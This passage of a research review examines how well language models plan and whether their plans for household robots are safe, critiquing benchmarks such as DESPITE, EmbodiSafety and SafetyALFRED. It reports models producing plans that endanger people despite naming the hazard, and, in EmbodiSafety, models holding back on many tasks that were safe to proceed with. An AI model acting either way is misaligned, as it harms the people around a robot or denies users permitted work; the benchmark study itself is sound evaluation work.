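| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Programming | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |

In the first row, lowering the temperature alone closes about two thirds of the gap to the trained model. The full method closes 87% of it but uses nearly nine times as many tokens per answer. I would expect this to be stronger evidence than a high pass@k, but that depends on a condition that planning may not meet.

 

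A program can bring out correct answers without a checker, provided they are already among the model's most likely answers. But 90% of Qwen3-14B's Blocksworld answers were format errors, so a method that favours likely answers might only produce more of these errors.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite of what Yue and colleagues claim, for training that presents problems in a planned order. On the other side, the model report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes two recent base models, from Qwen and Nvidia, that can solve difficult reasoning tasks without worked examples but seldom do. The model's developers score base models by pass@k partly because these models make so many formatting errors.

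### Why plans may be different

Neither Yue and colleagues nor Karan and Du tested planning. A plan is easier to ruin than many other answers because one bad step is enough. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it completes a four-step plan 81% of the time, a 50-step plan 8% of the time and a 200-step plan about once in 28,000 tries. The two hypotheses are therefore hard to tell apart for long plans, because a modest gain in reliability at each step would look like a new ability.

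One result casts doubt on the idea that repeated sampling would find correct plans in an untuned model's output. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 2,740 Blocksworld problems with three to 12 blocks. Before training, the model solved 0.0% of them in each of three runs. A rate that rounds to 0.0% is below 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Even if the model were equally likely to solve every problem, a hundred tries at each would solve at most about 5% of them.

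That estimate holds only for the way the researchers ran the model, which may have hidden some of its ability. The model had to write one action at a time in a special markup and could use a command to return to an earlier step. It averaged 114 of these commands and almost 200 steps per problem, so it may not have understood the procedure. After training on about 3,000 problems with correct plans, it solved 29%, or 50% when the training also included failed attempts. The paper calls the model before this training a "base model", but by Qwen's naming convention Qwen3-4B is the post-trained version.

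### From PlanBench to Gemini 3.1 Pro

The best-known evidence that language models can't plan comes from PlanBench, a benchmark that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023. As Corrêa and colleagues recount, its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Early models did badly even on these. When researchers replaced the names of actions and objects with meaningless ones, some models solved none of the problems. Valmeekam and colleagues argued that the models recalled plans similar to ones they had seen, rather than working out how each action changes the world.

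These results describe the models of their time. Corrêa and colleagues made 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, some of them far larger, with up to 477 blocks. Each model got one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt held the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The researchers then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string. Out of 360 tasks, the models and the best classical planner solved:

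| Planner | Normal names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |

With one attempt per task, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 over Scorpion Maidu is too small to show that it is the better planner overall. The two also have different strengths. Gemini solved all 45 Spanner tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Childsnack, where the planner must make sandwiches for children with allergies, Gemini solved 44 and Scorpion Maidu 23. Scorpion Maidu did better in Rovers, which involves coordinating several vehicles on another planet, solving 31 tasks to Gemini's 16.

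Scrambling the names in a planning task doesn't affect a classical planner, which never uses their meaning. With scrambled names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and DeepSeek-R1 about 40% fewer, so both had relied considerably on the names' meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer, but it often used far more reasoning tokens.

A model might still recognise a familiar puzzle behind the random strings. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently did so in four domains, including Blocksworld, and never in the other four. Its score fell by seven tasks in both groups, from 104 to 97 where it recognised the domain and from 141 to 134 where it didn't. If its score depended on recognition, the drop should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognise, so recalling known puzzles can't explain most of its success.

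DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gibibytes of graphics memory, while the classical planners ran with 8 gibibytes of ordinary memory and typically took seconds on the tasks they solved.

### What made the newer models better?

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have no documented training for planning, but they have had a great deal of other post-training. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training on reasoning problems probably explains its improvement over GPT-4.1, from 20 tasks to 205. They did not test this, and the two models differ in other ways. Because the prompt asked only for the plan, GPT-4.1 had to start writing it at once, whereas GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from working through the problem before answering.

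An older comparison gives a rough idea of how much models gain from room to reason. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested models with and without an extended "thinking" mode on 93 problems from past planning competitions. Thinking raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's score from 58.1% to 63.4%, or five more problems, and quadrupled its planning time. Gemini 2 Flash rose from 23.7% to 35.5%, although its thinking version was a separate experimental variant and may have been trained differently. The prompt asked every model to outline its reasoning first, so the ordinary versions also had some room to reason. The problems had been public for years, and the models may have seen solutions to them.

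*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how the newer models use that room. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, gave Gemini 3 Pro problems in which it had to dig chosen blocks out of many towers and stack them. On the problems it solved, the length of its reasoning grew linearly with the length of the shortest plan, at about 47 tokens per step. Published summaries of that reasoning show the model listing the blocks above each target and removing them in order. It seems to carry out a procedure in writing, which a model that must answer immediately cannot do.

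Gemini also found shortest plans for large problems when Bohnet and colleagues restated the problems as changes to an abstract graph, with no blocks or table, though it began to fail earlier. In one series, with up to 220 blocks to retrieve, about 58% of its plans were valid and only 21% were as short as possible, so the abstract's claim that its plans track the shortest possible length with "near-perfect precision" is too generous.

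These experiments show that a language model can plan after enough post-training and with enough reasoning, but not how much of that ability it had before post-training. Researchers could test this on the base model of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek has also published. They could give it the same 360 tasks, let it reason at length, and use VAL to check a few hundred attempts at each task. If the base model solved most of the tasks that DeepSeek-R1 solves, including those with long plans, the reliability hypothesis would hold for planning too.

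## Do models that plan better also plan more safely?

A plan that works can still hurt someone, so the progress from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro on formal planning problems doesn't show whether newer models plan more safely. In November 2025, Zhang and colleagues measured planning and safety separately in 23 models using DESPITE, their benchmark of 12,279 robot tasks. Better planners were somewhat safer on average, but among the five models whose plans worked more than 90% of the time, the share of working plans that were also safe ranged from 48% to 81%.

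All 23 models had general post-training, and none has documented training in safe planning for robots. Most of the results come from a "hard split" of 1,044 tasks. To choose these tasks, the researchers ran seven models on the whole benchmark and kept the tasks on which the fewest succeeded.

### How the benchmark hides a danger

In the knife and child example, the model's description of the task includes the fact `child_near(table)` but not the rule that makes leaving the knife there dangerous. A validator checks the plan twice, first without the danger rule, to see whether the plan works, and then with it, to see whether the danger counter stays at zero. If no child were near the table, leaving the knife there would pass both checks.

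The researchers asked for a safe plan in the prompt, so the models had a general warning but no hint of what the danger was. They also told the models to return only a list of actions. A model with no separate reasoning stage therefore had to begin its answer with the first step of its plan.

The benchmark's supplement, *DESPITE*, follows one task from start to finish. The task began as a hospital record of a ten-year-old who had cut a finger with a knife. DeepSeek-V3.1 turned the record into a task for a cleaning robot, which must throw away a knife on a kitchen counter. The unsafe plan has four actions: go to the counter, grasp the knife by the blade, go to the bin and drop it in. The safe plan has five, because the robot must locate the handle before grasping it.

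### Four ways to score the plans

Zhang and colleagues report four percentages for each model:

- *Feasibility* ($F$) is the share of plans that reach the goal, whether or not they are safe.
- *Safety* ($S$) is the share of plans that reach the goal and trigger no danger.
- *Safety precision* ($S/F$) is the share of working plans that are safe.
- *Safety intention* ($SI$) is the share of plans that trigger no danger when the validator ignores whether they could run.

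The last measure separates plans that all score zero on $S$. Suppose a model's plan has the robot grasp the knife by its handle but leaves out the step that locates the handle. The plan can't run, so it scores zero, just like a plan to grasp the blade.

The validator calculates safety intention by *relaxed execution*. Before each action, it changes the state so that the action's preconditions hold, then applies all the action's effects, including any danger. It skips actions that the task does not define. The plan counts as safe in intention if the danger counter is still at zero at the end. The plan with the missing step passes because none of its actions touch the blade.

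Safety intention measures less than its name suggests. Under the formula, an empty plan gets a perfect score, and so does a plan made up entirely of invented actions. A model can therefore score well either by identifying the danger or by writing a plan too broken to reach it.

The main check on the measure also can't show whether $SI$ means anything for infeasible plans, which are the reason for having it. Zhang and colleagues compared $SI$ with $S$ on 110,001 plans and found no feasible plan on which the two disagreed. The two must agree on feasible plans, because all the preconditions already hold and relaxed execution changes nothing. The comparison did help find four programming errors. For infeasible plans, the evidence is a hand check of 50 plans, in which the human judgement agreed with the label every time.

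### Near-perfect planners can be dangerous

These are the results on the hard split for ten of the 23 models, in per cent:

| Model | $F$ | $S$ | $S/F$ | $SI$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.6 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking | 99.3 | 56.3 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 44.8 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
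| GPT-5.1, without reasoning | 72.5 | 36.3 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 53.2 | 16.8 | 31.5 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5 | 21.6 | 41.2 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 51.4 | 19.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best planner. It failed to produce a working plan on only 0.4% of the tasks but produced a dangerous one on 28.3%. (The body of the paper gives 28.7%, which also counts the 0.4% that did not work.) GPT-5 planned about as well and was ten percentage points safer, though nearly one in five of its working plans still triggered a danger. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's working plans were dangerous.

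Two small OpenAI models show even more clearly that a model can plan well without planning safely. On the full benchmark, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini had nearly the same feasibility, at 99.0% and 99.8%, but their safety intention was 52.0% and 88.1%.

### Does reasoning make plans safer?

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro each had a safety intention above 70%. All three are closed models that reason before they answer. The open models and the two closed models that ran without reasoning all scored 57% or lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that high safety awareness may need both reasoning and some undisclosed part of the companies' training, but they consider this tentative because so few models score highly.

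The training methods that the companies disclose don't explain the gap. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 for safety in the same way, by rewarding safe answers, yet their safety intention differs by 27 points. The obvious difference in this test is that GPT-5 had a high reasoning setting and GPT-5.1 did not reason, though the two models also differ in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with thinking on and off, which allows a closer comparison. Thinking raised feasibility by 48 points, from 51.4% to 99.3%, and safety intention by 10.5 points. They emphasise that the safety intention score with thinking on is still within the range of the other open models. But the safety gain is well outside the margins of error, and larger than the difference they found between open models a hundredfold apart in size.

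Another reason the size of DeepSeek's gain is uncertain is that the version without thinking was on the panel that selected the hard tasks. Many tasks are in the hard split because that version failed them. Its feasibility on the full benchmark was 78.3%, so the 48-point jump exaggerates how much thinking helps on a typical DESPITE task.

Two Qwen models planned worse with thinking. Qwen3-Next-80B's feasibility score fell from 44.3% to 22.5%, and its safety score fell from 15.7% to 3.2%. The *DESPITE* supplement suggests that habits learned from mathematics and programming, such as trying every option, may hurt on everyday tasks. A simpler possible explanation is that the researchers capped these models' output at 4,096 tokens, which a thinking model can use up before it reaches the plan. They left DeepSeek's thinking version at its provider's default limit. The Qwen results are therefore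 poor evidence that reasoning makes plans worse.

### Does size make plans safer?

Zhang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each score across the 18 open models, which range from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. For every tenfold increase in size:

- feasibility rose by 26.8 points (95% interval 17.3 to 39.9)
- safety rose by 12.0 points (6.2 to 21.3)
- safety intention rose by 4.5 points (1.5 to 7.2)

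From Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 405B, feasibility rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while safety intention rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. The researchers conclude that larger open models produce more safe plans mainly because more of their plans work. They also calculate that an open model would need about 200,000 trillion parameters to match GPT-5's safety intention. This figure is better read as an illustration that size alone won't close the gap than as a forecast.

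The broad conclusion is probably right, but the narrow interval overstates how certain we can be that safety intention barely changes with model size. Almost none of the smallest models' plans worked, so Llama 3.2 3B's safety intention of 41% may mostly reflect plans that skip steps or name actions that don't exist. Zhang and colleagues give no baseline for random or empty plans. If broken plans inflate the scores of small models, awareness of danger grows faster with size than the 4.5-point estimate. The 18 models also come from different companies and generations, so the lines don't separate the effect of size from that of training.

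Models that plan better tend to plan more safely, but the tendency is too weak to rely on for any one model. Zhang and colleagues' supplement gives a correlation of 0.74 between $F$ and $SI$ across the 23 models. Leaving out the three high scorers reduces it to about 0.52. Neither figure fits their claim that planning ability and safety awareness are "orthogonal", meaning independent of each other.

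### Is safety the product of planning and awareness?

The paper sums up its results in a formula:

$$S \approx F \times SI$$

For GPT-5, the formula gives 99.5% × 81.4% = 81.0%, which matches the measured safety. For Qwen3-Coder, it gives 53.2% × 47.2% = 25.1%, but the measured safety was 16.8%, so the formula overstates how often this model plans safely by about half.

A little algebra shows why the formula fits one model so much better than the other. Let $q$ be the share of *infeasible* plans that trigger no danger under relaxed execution. Because $SI$ and $S$ always agree on feasible plans, safety intention is a weighted average:

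$$SI = F \cdot \frac{S}{F} + (1-F)\,q$$

Multiplying by $F$ and subtracting $S$ gives the error of the formula:

$$F \cdot SI - S = F(1-F)\left(q - \frac{S}{F}\right)$$

The factor $F(1-F)$ is close to zero when nearly all or nearly none of a model's plans work, so in both cases the formula is almost certain to fit, whatever the model is like. GPT-5's perfect match therefore shows only that almost all of its plans were feasible.

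The formula does worse on the ten models that test it best, those with a feasibility between 20% and 90%. For eight of them, 31% to 41% of working plans were safe, while their safety intention was 46% to 56%. The formula overestimates safety for all ten, by three to eight percentage points. This error matters most for the weaker planners, such as Qwen3-235B, for which the formula gives 13.1% and the measured safety is 8.2%.

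The paper's regression looks much better than this, with an $R^2$ of 0.99, which means that the product accounts for 99% of the differences in safety between models. But the models' safety scores range from 0% to 81%, and over such a wide range, errors of several points barely lower $R^2$. The fitted line also has an intercept of minus four points. Zhang and colleagues describe this as near zero, but four points is half of Qwen3-235B's safety score.

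The errors all go the same way because infeasible plans look safer than feasible ones. From the published figures, $q$ is between 56% and 66% for the ten models in the middle. Infeasible plans may look safer for at least two reasons. Safe plans usually have an extra step, such as locating the knife's handle, which is one more chance to break a precondition. Safe plans would then fail more often, leaving too many unsafe ones among the plans that work. Broken plans may also leave out steps at random, including dangerous ones.

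Safety intention is the fairer measure of a model's awareness if the first explanation is correct, and safety precision is fairer if the second is. The answer also affects what to expect from training. If a developer taught Qwen3-Coder to write feasible plans every time and changed nothing else, about 47% of its plans would be safe under the first explanation and about 32% under the second. Either way, most of its plans would be dangerous, and more of the dangerous plans would be feasible than before.

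### Which dangers do models miss?

To find out what makes a task hard, Zhang and colleagues counted how many of the seven panel models failed each of the 12,279 tasks. Long plans made tasks harder to plan but had much less effect on whether a model avoided the danger. Safety depended more on how many extra actions the safe plan needed compared with the unsafe one. The safe plan was on average 0.4 actions longer in tasks where all seven models avoided the danger, and 1.3 actions longer in tasks where none did.

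Models had more trouble avoiding dangers that involve social rules than physical ones. DESPITE includes physical dangers, such as burns and collisions, and *normative* ones, such as breaches of privacy, disturbances and actions taken without consent. Normative dangers made up 16% of the tasks on which every panel model avoided the danger and 43% of those on which none did. Planning difficulty can't be the cause, since normative tasks need slightly shorter plans (4.3 actions on average, against 5.2). GPT-5's plans worked about equally often for both kinds, but 87% were safe on physical tasks and 64% on normative ones.

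In one normative task, a robot delivers items to passengers in an aircraft cabin and should switch to silent mode before it moves. In another, a robot changes the sheets in a bedroom at a scheduled time and should first check whether anyone is there. The unsafe plans do the job as described but leave out these precautions. According to the supplement, an estimated 90% of the physical dangers would be directly observable, as a spill or a collision is, compared with 14% of the normative ones.

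Models are also weak at protecting objects that have nothing to do with the task. A robot may knock over the glass beside the cup it is fetching, or spill something on a nearby surface. On the hard split, Gemini 3 Pro planned safely on about 72% of the tasks that endangered a person and 62% of those that endangered an object or the surroundings. Only 87 hard tasks are of the second kind, so the gap for a single model could be due to chance, but the other leading models also did worse on these tasks.

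The *DESPITE* supplement also claims that models are consistently safest when the robot itself is at risk, which the paper's own breakdown contradicts. For DeepSeek with thinking, the paper gives a safety score of 58.9% when people are at risk and 46.9% when the robot is, while the supplement gives 57.5% and 60.2%. Only the paper's figures are consistent with the model's overall score, so the supplement's claim is best ignored.

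### Two irrelevant actions are enough to lower safety

Most DESPITE tasks list few actions beyond those needed for the goal or for safety. A real robot can do many things that have no bearing on the job at hand. To test the effect of this, Zhang and colleagues took 50 tasks and added between two and 64 actions that changed nothing about the danger. The averages for seven models, in per cent, were:

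| Irrelevant actions added | Feasibility | Safety | Safety intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5 | 56.6 | 75.6 |
| 2 | 71.8 | 49.0 | 63.4 |
| 8 | 69.6 | 42.9 | 57.6 |
| 64 | 56.8 | 30.4 | 52.5 |

Adding two irrelevant actions left feasibility almost unchanged but lowered safety intention by 12 points, more than the next 62 actions did together. The paper measures the decline from two added actions to 64, so it leaves out this larger initial drop. Claude Haiku 4.5's safety intention averaged 52% with irrelevant actions, down from 83% without them. GPT-5-mini's fell from 89% to 65%, although its plans worked as often as before. Adding irrelevant objects had little effect.

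Two extra actions are not much of a distraction, so there may be another explanation. When a task has no irrelevant actions, an action that the goal doesn't require is probably there for safety. A model could therefore choose the action for locating a knife's handle without recognising that blades are dangerous to hold. Adding other unneeded actions removes this clue. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, all the scores on the original tasks overstate how well the models recognise danger.

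### What the percentages do not show

The 28.3% for Gemini 3 Pro comes from hard tasks that the researchers picked because other models had failed them, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would endanger someone in an ordinary kitchen. The choice of tasks makes a large difference. The researchers also tested three models from outside the main study, including Mistral Large, on 100 random tasks from each split. On the easier tasks, which make up more than 90% of the benchmark, 68 of Mistral Large's plans worked and 64 were safe, compared with 23 and seven on the hard tasks.

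Even the easier tasks are unusual, because each contains a danger written by a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which also wrote the planning problems. It was instructed to make the safe plan at least one action longer than the unsafe one, though some finished tasks break this rule. The tasks therefore favor models that add every available check over models that prefer short plans.

Some of the dangers are also contrived. In the task made from the hospital record, grasping the knife by its blade counts as dangerous only if the kitchen is cluttered. It also isn't clear whose finger would be cut if a robot held the blade.

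Human reviewers rejected 55.1% of the tasks from NormBank, the database of social norms. The 4,750 that remain are 39% of the benchmark but just over half of the tasks on which all seven panel models chose the danger. The tasks that look hardest for models are concentrated in the group where reviewers most often found the danger unconvincing or out of place. In one of the remaining tasks, a robot looks for metal objects in a backyard, and its plan counts as unsafe unless it first gets the homeowner's permission. Many people would think that unnecessary if the homeowner had sent the robot. Part of the gap between normative and physical dangers may come from disagreement about what counts as a danger.

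Finally, the models received a written description that included every relevant fact. A robot that relies on vision has more ways to fail, since it may not see the child at all. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that can't plan safely with a complete description is unlikely to do better with a camera, so their failure rates are a lower bound for robots in use. That conclusion goes too far, because the tasks were chosen to be difficult and a real robot may have other safeguards between the model and the motors. The results show that capable planners can miss dangers they had the information to avoid, but not how often this would happen in a home.

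### Newer models and other benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues' project page lists no results for models released after their study. Two other benchmarks give some idea of whether the problem has persisted, though neither repeats the DESPITE experiment.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) also gave models written descriptions with unstated hazards, but in much larger scenes. A task might be to heat a slice of potato when the microwave has a metal spoon in it, one of the potatoes has expired and the plate is dirty. A scene has 96 objects and 12 hazards on average, and a task takes about 22 steps. The researchers wrote rules that determine what is hazardous, and every task has at least one safe solution.

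Gemini 3 Pro completed 78% of these tasks safely. None of the other eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, reached 65%. Gemini 3 Pro also outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.5 on DESPITE, so the difference there is less likely to come from how DeepSeek-V3.1 generated the tasks. But the two sets of percentages are not comparable. *CAPSafe* tasks are several times longer, so more of the failures may be planning failures, and *CAPSafe* counts leaving a cabinet open as a hazard.

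*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the models of late 2026 by showing them generated pictures of a robot at work, either a single image or a sequence, and asking what the robot should do. The model could choose to proceed, refuse, ask a question or continue with precautions. In a sequence it could also recover from a mistake or call a person. To get credit, it had to pick the right response, identify the risk and propose a workable next action. A language model graded the last two.

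| Model | Fully correct, single images | Fully correct, sequences | Proceeded when it should not have | Held back when it was safe to proceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 4.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 6.5% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.3% | 57.4% | 5.7% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% | 60.9% | 5.7% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8% | 37.0% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

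The last two columns are for single images. All four newer models did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the second-highest safety score in DESPITE. But even the best got only about six in ten decisions entirely right, and on sequences GPT-6 Astra was slightly behind the older GPT-5.5.

Few of these errors were reckless. On single images, GPT-6 Astra went ahead in 6.5% of the cases that called for a refusal, a question or a precaution, but it held back in 41.7% of the cases where it was safe to proceed. DESPITE can't detect this excessive caution because it required models to write a plan, did not let them refuse or ask the user anything, and did not penalize unnecessary actions. A robot could therefore do very well on DESPITE and still be too cautious to be of much use in a home.

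## Which safety knowledge is missing, and which is present but unused?

When a model in DESPITE left the knife where the child could reach it, Zhang and colleagues could tell that the plan was dangerous but not why the model had written it. There are at least three possible reasons:

- *Missing knowledge*: the model doesn't connect a knife on a table with harm to a child.
- *Unused knowledge*: the model would name the danger if someone asked, but ignores it when planning.
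- *Missing site facts*: the model knows the general danger but lacks a fact about this kitchen or this robot, for instance that the child can open the drawer.

Robots have limits of their own that a model can't learn from general text. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) tests whether models stay within these limits, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm.

The remedy depends on the reason. A developer can teach missing knowledge before deployment, and can prompt or train a model to use what it knows. Site facts have to come from sensors, manuals or people on the spot. Some simple tests help to tell the three apart, if "knows" means only that the model answers correctly when asked:

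| Test | Result | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the scene fully and ask what is dangerous | Wrong answer | Missing knowledge |
| Ask, then have the same model plan in the same scene | Right answer, dangerous plan | Unused knowledge |
| Add a reminder that names no hazard | Safer plan | Unused knowledge |
| Add a fact about the scene or the machine | Safer plan | Missing site facts |
| Add the safety rule itself | Safer plan | Missing or unused knowledge |

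The last test can't distinguish between the first two gaps, because a rule may either supply missing knowledge or prompt the model to use knowledge it already has. If the plan is still dangerous when the model has the rule and all the facts, the model probably can't turn the rule into actions.

### The stove left on

*A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafePlan-Bench, a benchmark of 2,027 household tasks covering eight types of hazard, including fire, falls, breakages and water. To find realistic dangers, the researchers first ran several planners on existing household tasks and noted what went wrong. Some planners left the fridge open after taking food out, which people designing tests might not have thought to check. Language models playing roles such as firefighter and parent then invented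 more tasks of the same kind.

The benchmark has one set of rules for each step and another for the final state. In the notation used earlier, a plan is safe if

$$c_{\text{proc}}(a_i, s_{i-1}) \text{ holds for every step } i, \text{ and } c_{\text{term}}(s_n) \text{ holds}$$

where $c_{\text{proc}}$ is the rule for steps and $c_{\text{term}}$ the rule for the final state. Pouring cleaner straight onto the floor breaks a step rule, because someone could slip. The safe way is to pour it onto a cloth. Cooking a meal and leaving the stove on breaks the rule for the final state, although every step was harmless when the robot took it.

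GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, wrote safe plans for 82% to 83% of the tasks. Across all the methods tested, planners broke the final-state rules more often than the step rules. Huang, Ding and colleagues conclude that language models can avoid an immediately unsafe action but struggle with hazards that build up over a long sequence of actions. Another possible reason is that the goal "cook some food" doesn't require turning the stove off afterwards.

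However, these are counts of violations, which also depend on how many chances a planner had to commit each kind. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives rates, which show the opposite pattern. It tested models that worked from camera images in 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 risks. A robot had to deal with some risks before a particular step, for example by wiping a dirty plate before putting an apple on it, and with others afterwards, for example by turning off the stove. With only a general reminder to consider hazards, Qwen2.5-VL-72B handled 19.4% of the "before" risks that arose and 53.2% of the "after" risks. InternVL3-78B handled 18.3% and 81.8%.

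The two findings are compatible because about three quarters of the risks in *IS-Bench* are of the "after" kind. At these rates, Qwen would have missed about 76 "before" risks and 138 "after" risks if all 388 had arisen. It was much better at handling "after" risks, but a simple count of misses would make it look worse at them.

The household tasks in *CAPSafe* suggest that the pattern also depends on the planner. Farag and colleagues had each model review its own plan for hazards before carrying it out. Averaged over the models, 67% of the unsafe runs had hazards only during the task, 19% only afterwards and 14% both. For Gemini 3 Pro, the best planner, hazards left afterwards accounted for 62% of the unsafe runs. A weak planner may leave fewer of these hazards because it never reaches the steps that create them, such as opening a cupboard that should later be closed.

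### What a safety instruction changed

SafePlan-Bench did not ask GPT-4 whether a stove should be left on, so its failures could come from missing or unused knowledge. A smaller trial by the same researchers bears on this more directly. They gave GPT-4 tasks from VirtualHome and from Behavior-1K, another household benchmark, with and without an explicit safety instruction in the prompt. People who had only the definitions of the eight hazards then judged the plans. These are the percentages they found unsafe:

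| Planning method | Benchmark | No safety instruction | With safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with worked examples | VirtualHome | 16.28 | 11.63 |
| GPT-4 with worked examples | Behavior-1K | 19.77 | 15.50 |
| GPT-4 in LLM-Planner | VirtualHome | 15.50 | 14.34 |
| GPT-4 in LLM-Planner | Behavior-1K | 15.89 | 14.34 |

All these percentages are consistent with 258 tasks per benchmark. If that was the number, the instruction cut GPT-4's unsafe plans from 42 to 30 in the first row and from 51 to 40 in the second. Either drop alone could be due to chance, but the two together are more convincing. With LLM-Planner, an existing planning method, the instruction changed the number of unsafe plans by only three or four.

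If the instruction named no hazards, the improvement must have come from knowledge that GPT-4 already had. In that case, at least about a quarter of its unsafe plans in the first two rows were due to unused knowledge. But Huang, Ding and colleagues describe the instruction only as "explicit safety-related instructions", which could include actual rules, so GPT-4 may also have learned something from it. The remaining unsafe plans weren't necessarily due to missing knowledge either, because a sentence in a prompt is a weak way to get a model to use what it knows.

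The researchers also asked the models to rate their confidence in each action. For unsafe plans, the average was above 85% in every case, and GPT-4's rose slightly, to 90% or more, with the safety instruction. They attribute this to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, but that doesn't follow from the numbers. A model's stated confidence could reflect only whether turning on the stove will cook the food, and not what happens afterwards. Since unsafe plans received such high ratings, a high rating is no reason to trust a plan. The trial doesn't show whether confidence was lower for unsafe plans than for safe ones, because the researchers give no figures for safe plans.

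In one condition, *IS-Bench* prompted models to list possible risks before planning, without naming any hazards. This raised the share of "before" risks that Qwen2.5-VL-72B handled from 19.4% to 52.7%, so the model already had much of the necessary knowledge. But the reminder also disrupted its planning, as task completion fell from 66.5% to 49.1%, and the share of tasks it completed safely hardly changed (27.3% to 29.8%). When prompted this way, InternVL3-38B also handled more "before" risks but fewer "after" risks.

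### Asking and planning in the same scene

The best way to tell missing knowledge from unused knowledge is to ask a model about a hazard and then have it plan around the same hazard. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) did this with eleven models in 30 simulated kitchens. In one scene, a phone lies in the sink where the robot is about to wash a knife. One copy of the model acts as a safety inspector and reports whether there is a hazard, while another copy chooses the robot's next action.

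The planner's prompt included an instruction to deal with hazards and an example from a different hazard type. At each step the planner also received the correct history of actions, so an earlier mistake could not keep it from reaching the hazard. It succeeded only if it chose the one action that removes the hazard and labeled the action's purpose as hazard removal.

When the models received a text description of the scene along with the image, Gemini 2.5 Pro named 92.5% of the hazards but dealt with only 60.1%. Qwen 3 VL 32B named 57.2% and dealt with 19.7%. These averages don't show how often a model ignored a hazard that it had named, but the paper also gives the share of scenes $A$ in which the inspector and the planner both succeeded or both failed. With $Q$ for the share named and $E$ for the share dealt with, the share named but not dealt with is

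$$u = \frac{(1-A) + (Q-E)}{2}$$

because $1-A$ is the share of scenes in which exactly one of them succeeded. The other shares follow from this one. In per cent, averaged over the six types of hazard:

| Model | Named and dealt with | Named only | Dealt with only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59 | 34 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5-ER | 43 | 35 | 3 | 19 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 16 | 41 | 3 | 39 |
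| Gemma 3 27B | 6 | 35 | 1 | 58 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as an inspector, had named 84% of the hazards it failed to deal with, compared with 51% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma. The strongest model therefore mostly failed to use knowledge it had, while the weaker models often failed to name the hazard at all. The Gemini 2.5 Pro percentages are rough because cost limited its test to 100 examples.

Torres-Fonseca and colleagues use $A$ to measure how well knowledge and behaviour agree, and find that it tends to fall as models get larger. We can conclude little from this trend, because a model can score high on $A$ by neither naming hazards nor dealing with them. The small Qwen 3 VL 4B has the highest score, 72.2%, but it named only 31.2% of the hazards and dealt with 9.2%.

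The researchers think the models put the task ahead of the hazard. In scenes without a hazard, Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the expected action 80.7% of the time, which shows it could follow the task. In hazardous scenes, most of the models' wrong actions were steps towards the task's goal.

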